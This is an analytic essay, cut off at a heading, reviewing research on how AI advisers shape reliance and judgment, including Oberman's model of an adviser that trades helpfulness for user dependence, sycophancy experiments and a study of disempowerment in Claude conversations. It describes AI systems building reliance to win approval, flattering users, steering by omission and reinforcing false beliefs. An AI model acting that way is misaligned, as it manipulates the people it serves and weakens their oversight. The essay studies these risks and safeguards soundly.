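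Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users of X to either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became more likely to disapprove of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Their party loyalties did not detectably change.

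Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. The researchers found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed, which likely explains the result.

Influence can therefore last by changing what someone reads later, even if no single post leaves a lasting impression. A ministry's archive could have a similar effect. If a briefing that omits the hydrologist's letter is filed, the system may retrieve that briefing for the next project on the same river, and the omission will carry over even if the official has forgotten the first barrier. Nobody has tested this in a ministry, but it would be fairly easy to look for.

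The asymmetry also changes how to read earlier experiments. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. The algorithms may have had no political influence, or, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, they may already have had an influence that switching them off did not undo. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes a further weakness of experiments that compare individual users. People with a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through the algorithm and passed on, so the comparison can miss an effect on the whole network.

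One of the researchers behind the X experiment told PsyPost (2026) that the effects were small but had emerged in seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. A longer experiment gives little support for assuming that the effects grow in proportion to time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Its five alternative algorithms promoted material such as constructive posts and reliable news. Together, they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

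*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that changed how much hostile political content people saw on X. According to Stray and colleagues, it produced a shift of 2.1 degrees in about ten days. Six months of changed feeds therefore produced no larger a shift than ten days had. This is not a clean test, because the two experiments altered the feeds in different ways and the longer one could not change what people saw in mobile apps. But if such effects built up steadily, the longer experiment should probably have found a much larger one.

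### Other trials that lasted several weeks

Several other long trials of chatbots measured feelings and habits more than political opinions. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured, according to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026). People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but their heavier use may have been a symptom of their problems rather than the cause. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot and volunteered more about themselves as the sessions went on, whichever version they used.

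A fact-checking trial comes closer to the ministry's problem. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged true and false claims over four weeks, sometimes with an AI's help and sometimes alone. The AI's help made their judgments substantially more accurate, but when they then judged new claims alone, their accuracy declined from week to week.

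## A mathematical model of reliance that grows with use

A chatbot's effect on opinions mostly fades, but an official who forgets every argument in a briefing can still keep the habit of following briefings. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this habit mathematically and shows that an adviser's own messages can make a person more reliant on it. Oberman uses the model to test the old argument that an oracle, a machine that can only give advice, is safe because people are free to ignore it. Oberman replies that someone who is free to ignore any single answer can still drift, over a thousand answers, into ignoring almost none. The paper consists of definitions and proofs and contains no data, so it can show what follows from its assumptions but not how often they hold.

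### How reliance grows and fades

In each round of the model, an official reads a briefing and makes a decision. Their reliance, ε, is the probability that they do what the briefing recommends. The rest of the time they do what they would have done without it. At ε = 0 the official ignores the system, and at ε = 1 the system in effect makes the decisions.

Reliance changes after every round:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

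Here δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η (eta) measures how strongly the latest message builds new reliance. The term 1 − ε is how much room reliance has left to grow, since someone who already follows 90 per cent of the advice can't become much more reliant.

Suppose an official follows 20 per cent of recommendations, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Fading removes 5 per cent of 0.2, or 0.01, and the message adds 10 per cent of the remaining 0.8, or 0.08, so reliance rises to 0.27. As reliance grows, each message adds less and fading removes more, until the two are equal. Setting η(1 − ε) equal to δε gives a long-run level of η/(η + δ), which is about 67 per cent here. If reliance never fades, repeated messages of this kind push it towards 100 per cent, however small η is.

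Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver has the same goals but can't work out the route alone.

How much a message increases reliance need not depend on what it recommends. A briefing can make an official more reliant on the AI system even when it recommends what they already intended to do. An auditor who looked only for briefings that changed decisions would miss this effect.

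### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. The calculation assumes that the official chooses a plan and the system then sends whichever messages would damage it most. In the paper's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and when left alone always does the hard one. In the ministry, the hard task might be checking the soil survey before signing, and the easy one signing without checking. If the system always recommends signing without checking, an official with reliance ε still checks 1 − ε of the time. At 30 per cent reliance, they can guarantee an average of 70 checks in 100 files.

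Relying more on the system can never improve this guarantee. Suppose one official follows 30 per cent of the system's advice and a colleague follows 50 per cent. The system could send the colleague its most harmful recommendation 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise recommend whatever the colleague was already going to do. The colleague would then follow harmful advice in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of rounds, the same share as the official. The system can always do this and may be able to do something more harmful, so the colleague's guarantee cannot be better than the official's.

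This argument assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as before. Oberman calls this the "echo" assumption. Without it, greater reliance can reduce an adviser's power. For example, if a system could only recommend signing but its owner wanted the checks done, officials who obeyed it would work against the owner's wishes. The assumption fits a language model, which can write almost any recommendation, better than it fits a tool that can only raise alarms.

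Measuring the worst case follows a tradition in political philosophy that Oberman takes from Philip Pettit, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does. Suppose a benevolent system always recommends checking the survey. The official does every check, but can still guarantee only 1 − ε of them, because they could not fully resist if an update changed the recommendations. So ε measures how much the system could steer a person, which may be far more than it actually does.

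### When building reliance pays

In the model, the adviser's incentive to build reliance is approval. In each round, it can answer as helpfully as possible or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance, which might be a smooth briefing with few caveats. The second option reduces the adviser's approval by c in that round. But Oberman assumes that a more reliant user second-guesses less and so approves more of every later message, by α for each unit of reliance.

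Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much later approval counts, which is set by the *discount factor*, γ (gamma). At γ = 0.95, approval in the next round counts 95 per cent as much as approval now, approval in the round after that about 90 per cent as much, and so on. The weights on all the later rounds add up to γ/(1 − γ) = 19, so together those rounds count 19 times as much as the present one.

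If reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade, one reliance-building message adds αη to approval in every later round. It pays when αηγ/(1 − γ) is greater than c, which rearranges to:

γ > c/(αη + c)

Oberman's worked example sets α to 1, c to 0.1 and η to 0.01, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.95, the adviser loses 0.1 by sending the message and gains 0.01 × 19 = 0.19, so sending it is worthwhile. At γ = 0.90, the gain is only 0.09, and the adviser does best by simply answering.

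The return shrinks as reliance grows, because reliance has less room left to grow. At γ = 0.95 the return is 0.19 × (1 − ε), which falls to 0.1 when reliance reaches about 0.47. Each message closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap, so the adviser reaches that level after 64 rounds and gives only plain answers from then on. At that point the official can guarantee only about 53 checks in 100 files, and if reliance does not fade, that figure never recovers.

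The table applies Oberman's formulas to other discount factors, keeping α, c and η the same. The last column assumes that a reset returns reliance to zero after every session.

| Discount factor | Reliance at which building stops | Rounds to reach it | Longest session in which building never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Never starts | – | Any length |
| 0.92 | 0.13 | 14 | 25 rounds |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 | 15 rounds |
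| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 | 11 rounds |

Patience here means how much weight the process that shapes the system gives to later approval. A developer who trains a system only on ratings of single replies gives later approval no weight, so γ is zero and the model predicts plain answers. A supplier who selects versions by yearly renewals gives it a lot of weight. Oberman points out that this reverses a well-known economic model of addiction, in which impatient consumers are the ones who become addicted. Here the adviser does the planning instead of the consumer.

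Oberman chose the values of α, c and η for illustration, and modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If reliance faded by 5 per cent a round, the threshold in the worked example would rise to about 0.952, and an adviser with γ = 0.95 would never build reliance. Stronger messages can overcome the same rate of fading. Oberman computed a case with η at 0.1 and γ at 0.90 in which the adviser never stopped building reliance, which levelled off at two thirds. Someone would therefore have to measure how fast users' reliance on a particular briefing system grows and fades before using the model to determine whether that system has the incentive.

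### What three safeguards would limit

Oberman splits a person's loss into two parts and subtracts a credit for any help the adviser gives. The first part is the guarantee the person has lost over future decisions, which depends on their current reliance. The second, displacement, is the lasting effect of decisions the adviser has already steered.

A check made once, at launch, limits neither. Suppose the ministry establishes that officials currently ignore the system, and adds a rule that no message may shift an official's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Every message would pass, because that level is how often the official follows the advice, but the level would still rise. Oberman proves that a stricter standard at launch wouldn't help. For any starting level below complete reliance, and any claimed limit below total loss, some adviser is patient enough to exceed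 that limit.

That result is about what a launch check can certify. It doesn't mean losses will be large in practice. Oberman's paper also doesn't cover adaptive checks, such as a ministry measuring reliance every few months and acting on what it finds.

A fixed cap holds reliance below a set level whatever happens between the adviser and the user. The ministry could approximate one by having officials decide a random half of their files without a briefing. In the soil-survey example, a cap of 20 per cent means the official can always guarantee 80 checks in 100. The cap limits the influence of useful advice as well as harmful advice, and the adviser still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. The cap must also come from outside the relationship, and Oberman concedes that the institutions imposing it consist of people who use AI themselves.

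Even a tight cap on reliance does not usefully limit displacement. Suppose the official decides every month whether to keep a floodplain free of housing, and would always keep it free without the system's advice. A cap holds their reliance at 5 per cent, but every month the system recommends building. Each month there is a 5 per cent chance that the official follows the advice, and any houses built are permanent. After 45 months, there is a 90 per cent chance that the floodplain has houses on it. Oberman's proof uses a similar abstract world, with one good state and one bad state that nobody can leave.

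The size of that loss depends on when someone measures it. A planner looking ahead from the launch date, who discounts each month by 5 per cent, would expect to lose about half the floodplain's value, because discounting gives little weight to late losses. An auditor who arrives in month 45 will probably find all of it gone. Oberman proves that a cap limits the loss the planner expects, if the person keeps to their own best plan, but not the loss the auditor finds.

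Periodic resets work by removing the adviser's incentive to build reliance. If reliance returns to zero after every session, the adviser has only the rest of that session to recover what it loses by sending a message that builds reliance. With γ at 0.95, an adviser that sends such a message in the first round of a 15-round session loses 0.1 and gains at most 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds. In a 16-round session, the maximum gain is 0.102. An adviser that seeks only approval will therefore build reliance in 16-round sessions but not in 15-round ones.

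The switch is abrupt, but reliance increases only gradually as sessions get longer. In the 16-round session, the adviser uses only its first message to build reliance, which rises to 1 per cent. In a 30-round session, by the same arithmetic, the adviser builds reliance for 12 rounds, and reliance reaches about 11 per cent. The safe length also depends heavily on the adviser's skill. If each message built reliance ten times as fast, the longest safe session would be two rounds.

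A reset removes the incentive only for an adviser that seeks approval, and it doesn't limit influence within a session. An adviser with another aim, whose messages have an η of 0.1, could raise reliance from zero to 77 per cent by the end of a 15-round session. A reset also doesn't undo earlier decisions, so houses approved in one session would still be standing in the next.

The reset, which Oberman describes as a memory wipe, doesn't change the user's habits. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that reliance tended to be high from the first few conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. If officials return to 60 per cent reliance at the start of every session, the adviser has less to gain from building more reliance, but the officials can guarantee only 40 checks in 100 even before the adviser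 has said anything.

Deleting stored memories could still help in another way. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains that a system with memory can retrieve a belief that a user expressed in an earlier conversation and let it shape a later answer, even though the user never repeated it. Deletion would prevent this, but it would also remove records that people value. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes users who let the system keep track of their commitments and preferences, and then find it hard to manage without those records. A ministry would probably ask to switch off a reset that erased its system's memory of open files every evening.

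### People who learn

Oberman's equation contains no term for the quality of the advice, so good and bad advice build reliance equally. Jones and colleagues tested a similar idea by having people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted a reliable assistant's advice 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one's 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart, and the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time.

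Oberman's assumption therefore poorly describes tasks where mistakes soon come to light, such as following directions, but it fits flood barriers better because mistakes there may go unnoticed for longer. The participants had only five conversations, though, and the researchers chose questions that most people found hard. An experienced engineer could catch many errors in a briefing before a flood exposed them.

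In a rival model, reliance does respond to performance. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a person who delegates more whenever the AI's work is better than their own, and whose skill grows with practice and fades without it. Small differences in where they start can determine whether they end up highly skilled and delegating little, or unskilled and delegating nearly everything. A more capable AI increases the number of starting points that lead to low skill.

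In Huang and Vishnoi's model, reliance grows because delegating looks sensible at each step, without anyone trying to build it. This makes high reliance more plausible than Oberman's account alone does, since the adviser doesn't have to scheme or even seek approval. It also weakens the case for short sessions, because removing an adviser's incentive won't help if the user's own comparisons drive the change.

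Oberman also leaves out people who use the content of advice to make their own plan. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages well in this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't, so the model may overstate the loss for people who can. When reliance is complete, both are equally powerless because neither ever carries out their own plan.

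Learning from content can also mislead people. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who follow the laws of probability perfectly and start undecided on a yes-or-no question. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. A sycophantic chatbot picks whatever best supports the user's latest opinion. Sycophancy made users more likely to become 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer, even when the chatbot could report only true evidence.

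Warning the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic made such errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. When the chatbot could also fabricate evidence, the warning worked best against heavy sycophancy, because users noticed the pattern and stopped believing the chatbot. Chatbots that were sycophantic in 10 to 50 per cent of their replies still misled more users than an impartial one. An official who reads every briefing critically could therefore have low reliance in Oberman's sense and still reach the wrong view of a barrier.

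A single number for reliance hides differences in how much people rely on a system for different questions. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, participants came to see AI as more reliable but stayed wary where they saw risks to their data. An official might similarly follow a system's cost estimates but ignore its soil assessments. The official's average reliance across all files could then look moderate even if it were almost complete on the question that matters most.

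The number also doesn't distinguish an official who checks a recommendation before following it from one who follows it blindly. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) separates these cases. Its simulated users can work alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and they update their beliefs from the outcome. In one version they also copy their neighbours, so unchecked use can spread through a group. Oberman's model has one user and one adviser, so it doesn't cover decisions made by groups. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) covers these by tracking which combinations of people and AI systems can settle a decision.

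### Whether building reliance costs approval

The patience threshold exists only because the adviser gives something up to build reliance. If c is zero, any adviser that gives later approval any weight gains from building reliance, and resets remove the incentive only if they happen after every round. If α is zero, no adviser gains from building reliance.

The evidence on flattery suggests that c may often be zero or negative. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and placed more trust in both the competence and the integrity of the system that wrote them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people were given a choice of response styles, and most preferred the sycophantic one because it made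 them feel understood, not because its advice was better. These participants wanted help with personal problems. Officials might penalise a flattering briefing that missed a cost overrun, which would make c positive again.

The evidence for α is weaker. In *Tailored to you*, participants in every group found their chatbot more competent and useful as the sessions went on, as we would expect from Oberman's assumption. But they may just have learned to use it better. Nobody has tested whether making people more reliant causes them to rate the same answer more highly.

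If the adviser loses nothing by flattering, the worked example understates the risk of short sessions, and the adviser's patience matters less than Oberman's conclusion implies. Changing how developers reward a system would then help more than limiting how long people talk to it.

### Rivals and less hostile advisers

Oberman's official has only one adviser. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that several biased advisers can serve a user almost as well as an unbiased one if their biases roughly cancel. Its example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each system favours its sponsor's drug, but a suitable average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's own. Competition then pushes the systems to reveal what the doctor needs to know, provided the doctor understands how each one behaves and responds accordingly.

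In another version of the model, the user tests all the systems once and then uses only the best, instead of consulting all of them each time. This also works in theory, and it resembles how a ministry buys software. Neither version helps if all the systems are biased in the same direction. If three rival builders each owned a briefing system, the systems' biases might cancel out on who should build the barrier, but all three would still be biased towards building one.

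A second opinion also protects people less if the main adviser can predict it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that knows what a popular chatbot will recommend and adjusts its own advice to offset it. Suppose an official initially favours a 4-metre barrier, the ministry's system has a target of 5 metres, and the official chooses the simple average of their own view and all the advice they receive. Without a second opinion, the system recommends 6 metres and the official chooses 5. If the official always consults a chatbot that recommends 4 metres as well, the system recommends 7 and the official still chooses 5.

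The system misses its target only when it can't predict whether the official will consult the chatbot. If the official does so half the time, the system's best recommendation is about 6.3 metres, and the barrier ends up 15 centimetres above or 23 centimetres below the system's target. The model assumes that the official never becomes suspicious of exaggerated advice, but it still suggests that a ministry should make its second opinions hard to predict, for instance by using sources that the main system cannot query.

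A single adviser with its own agenda may also do less damage than Oberman's worst case. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to a user who decides a series of yes-or-no questions and an adviser that tries to get as many yeses as possible. As in the earlier example of the slanted adviser, a user who knows the adviser's strategy does no worse on average than they would alone. But the user gains nothing if the questions are unrelated, and otherwise gains at most half of what perfect information would add. An official who would get 7 of 10 approvals right alone could expect to get at most 8.5 right with the adviser's help.

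Oberman's user doesn't interpret the adviser's strategy, so they can do worse than they would alone. How much worse depends on what the advice recommends. In the small example, the recommendation is fixed in advance, and both the plain answer and the reliance-building message tell the person to do the worthless task. A desire for approval explains why the adviser would build reliance, but not why it would then recommend signing without a check. That recommendation must have a separate cause, such as an operator's instruction, a value built in during training, or an official's own preference for less work.

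### Goals and skills that change

Oberman holds the person's goals fixed and leaves changes in them to future work. This matters because someone whose wants have changed may not feel any loss. The political theorist Steven Lukes described shaping people's wants as a form of power in the 1970s. Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of such a change within three weeks. People who talked to a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and grew less satisfied with their real social lives. An official who came to prefer short briefings might similarly stop wanting the soil survey, and no limit on ε would detect the change.

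The model also assumes that people's unassisted skill never declines. Oberman acknowledges that it fades with disuse and that neither caps nor resets would restore it. In the model from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), someone who has lost nearly all their skill can't regain it even after the AI is gone, because relearning depends on the skill that remains.

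## What studies show about growing reliance on AI advice

Oberman's model shows how reliance on AI could grow, but finding out whether it does requires observation. Researchers have followed AI users for days, weeks and in one case more than a year. Their results provide evidence about whether reliance deepens with use, whether people rely on AI less when its advice is bad, and whether they approve of conversations that weaken their judgment. Most participants used chatbots for personal advice, quiz questions or news, so the evidence about officials is indirect.

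### Whether people rely on AI more over time

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small, and the average stayed near the bottom of the scale. Participants became both less positive and less negative about AI, so growing enthusiasm doesn't explain the rise. AI systems also improved a great deal during that time, so the survey can't show whether people depended on AI more out of habit or because the tools got better.

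A shorter trial can keep the AI system roughly the same throughout. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had details from a survey the user had filled in, and a third had no information about the user. Over the five days, people in all three groups became slightly more willing to take the chatbot's advice. Personalisation did not make them more gullible either. When the chatbot suggested uses for a household object in a test at the end, all three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions.

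Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking other people for advice. Over the five days, comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts fell among those who used the plain chatbot or the one with memory. It fell less among those whose chatbot used the survey, possibly because that chatbot seemed more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. If officials reacted the same way to daily briefings, they might become less inclined to phone the hydrologist. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so answering the same questions twice could have caused part of the fall.

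*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single conversation changes whom people turn to next. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute conversation, regardless of this preference. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

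Most of the gap between the two groups came from the human conversations rather than from AI drawing people in. Among people assigned to an AI, about 68 per cent had wanted one beforehand, and that share barely changed. Among those assigned to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5 per cent. They had found the stranger much less judgmental than they feared. The questions before and after differed slightly in wording, so these changes are approximate. Still, they suggest that contact with people can shift preferences back towards people, and a ministry might keep its officials willing to consult human experts by making sure they sometimes do.

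Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) calls this the most direct evidence of path dependence, in which earlier experiences shape later choices, and stresses that the shift did not require intensive use. However, the survey asked whom people would rather talk to about personal issues. Someone who had spent the month on other subjects had little reason to change their answer, so the trial doesn't show whether daily AI briefings would change whom an official consults about soil.

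In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people shifted slightly towards asking a sycophantic AI for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with a neutral AI. The shift appeared early and persisted, but seems to have stopped growing. Oberman's equation would produce that pattern if reliance grew quickly to its long-run level, but a single change of mind on the first day would too.

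### A month of help with fake news

An official who reads good briefings for years might learn to judge projects without them. The four-week trial in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* tested for that kind of learning with 67 people in three sessions. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, judged them again, and judged new ones alone.

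The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 per cent of conversations. But participants did not learn to do without its help. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in the first session, and almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

The evidence that participants lost a skill is weaker than that figure suggests. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. They seem to have recovered between sessions, so the larger drop may reflect tiredness or a short-lived habit of leaning on the chatbot. The study also had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI. There is firmer evidence that a month of correct explanations did not measurably improve people's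 own judgment.

Participants also voiced agreement with the chatbot more often, up from 23.0 per cent to 28.5 per cent, though the paper elsewhere gives the starting figure as 20.9 per cent. The researchers counted phrases such as "that makes sense", so the rise does not show that people had stopped checking. The chatbot was arguing for the right answer, so agreeing with it more often was reasonable.

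Based on participants' own accounts, the researchers classed 21 per cent of them as developing dependence and 12 per cent as growing more sceptical. The categories are loose, since they use the same participant, who admitted to having been "fairly passive", as an example of both.

### Whether people notice bad advice

Growing reliance would matter less if people cut back when the advice was poor. Experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that they do if someone tells them the right answer. In the first two experiments, on subjects such as physics and probability, the assistant had instructions to argue for a particular answer and built up a track record over four conversations with each student. In the fifth conversation, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

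The table gives the share of students the assistant persuaded in that last conversation, followed by the average shift in confidence towards its answer.

| Assistant's record | Students learned the answer each time | Students never learned the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95%, 48 points | 90%, 46 points |
| Right half the time | 80%, 30 points | 88%, 43 points |
| Always wrong | 61%, 19 points | 89%, 45 points |

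Students who received feedback relied less on an assistant with a worse record, though most still followed one that had just been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The percentages are high partly because the students were very unsure. In the first experiment, about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The first two experiments also ran at different times, but a third, which assigned feedback at random, found the same pattern. It used questions that students had answered correctly and very confidently.

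Students often followed assistants they recognised as less reliable. Those who received no feedback still judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the other two, yet they followed all three about equally. Among those who received feedback, 61 per cent accepted the always-wrong assistant's last answer, though the group afterwards rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. An official's sceptical remarks about a briefing system are therefore weak evidence that the official is resisting it.

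Students also couldn't tell whether the assistant was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them. They considered the two explanations about equally likely, although the assistant could answer correctly when asked to. Officials who noticed that a briefing was slanted might likewise report a software fault without suspecting that the slant was deliberate.

Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder for an AI assistant to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder. Confidence in a correct answer also gave some protection. Across the experiments, an AI assistant would persuade about 82 per cent of people to abandon a correct answer they held with 50 per cent confidence, compared with about 60 per cent of those who were 90 per cent confident. An official who already holds a confident, correct view therefore has some protection, but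 officials usually read a briefing because they don't yet have a view.

A good record may also make the occasional bad answer more dangerous. In a fourth experiment, with feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of people in the last conversation, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time. A perfect record barely helped human advisers (51 per cent against 45), perhaps because they explained even their correct answers badly. If officials respond as these participants did, years of being right would make a briefing system more persuasive, including when it left out the hydrologist's letter.

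### Why so much depends on feedback

People may keep relying too much on AI advice because they often don't find out promptly whether it was good. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why they don't. People mostly ask AI about things they don't know, which makes its errors hard for them to spot. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the advice was to blame, since a job application can be rejected for many reasons. Some questions about history or politics never get a definite answer.

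A flood barrier has most of these problems. By the time one fails, the official who approved it may have retired, and the ministry can blame the contractor, the weather or poor maintenance.

An institution can collect feedback that no individual gets. An official might wait decades to learn how one barrier performs in a serious flood. But if a ministry keeps records on 200 barriers, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of facing such a flood in a given year, an average of ten will be tested each year. The ministry could compare those results with the original briefings. It would also have to include projects it rejected, because a briefing can be wrong about a barrier that nobody built, though evidence on those projects is harder to get.

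The experiments exaggerate the problem in some ways. They offered no reward for accuracy, the conversations took place in a single sitting, and the assistant was trying to win the argument. Students received either a definitive answer or none, whereas an official hears objections from residents, engineers and auditors. These objections are less reliable than an answer key but better than nothing, and Jones and colleagues did not test whether they would be enough.

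### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people use an AI assistant for their own purposes rather than in an experiment. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the team had access to data that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also studying its own product.

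The researchers looked for *situational disempowerment*, in which a person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that are not their own, or acts against their values in a given situation. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade the person that the forest is only scrubland, or push them into ranking economic needs above the environment when that isn't their view. The person might also ask the AI to draft a public comment and submit one that misstates their position.

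A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. They then looked separately for signs that it had happened.

| Kind of distortion | How the potential arises | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI supports false beliefs or supplies false information | The AI confirms a user's belief in a government plot | 0.048% |
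| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action | The user leaves value-laden decisions to the AI | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases. Milder cases were much more common. The researchers identified 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, nearly 0.9 per cent of the sample.

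The risk was greatest in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. In some of the worst cases, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged, or assured people that strangers were following them. It mostly did this by agreeing with what users already believed, seldom by inventing facts.

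The ratings are approximate because another Claude model produced them. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who marked every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

### The gap between potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues explain disempowerment potential by comparing the AI to a doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about their own health, so the potential is always there, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor doesn't act in their interest. Similarly, asking Claude to write a difficult letter counts as potential action distortion even if the letter expresses exactly what the user thinks.

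The study counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation itself contained evidence of it. Some users returned to say they regretted sending a message that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others described ending a relationship or confronting someone because of a false belief that Claude had supported. The true rates are probably higher than those in the table, since many people who regret following advice never go back and say so.

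People may also fail to notice the harm. Most people who had acted on a false belief still held it and expressed no regret. If a briefing misled an official about a flood barrier, the official would likewise see nothing wrong until a flood came.

For the ministry, the study's main weakness is that it examined each conversation on its own. A rater who sees only a briefing and an official's reply can't know that the archive contained another letter. Raters can detect flattery and obvious dependence this way, but they would miss most cases where an AI steers an official by leaving information out. The lower rates in technical conversations are mildly reassuring about official work, but they don't rule out this kind of influence, which matters most there.

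### A rise that nobody can fully explain

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They sampled these from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual disempowerment increased in the summer and then fell towards the end of the year.

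Part of the rise came from a shift towards riskier subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest increase, but a model release alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the change took months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. Better models could also have raised the rate without making anyone more dependent. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have left ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

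### Whether people approve

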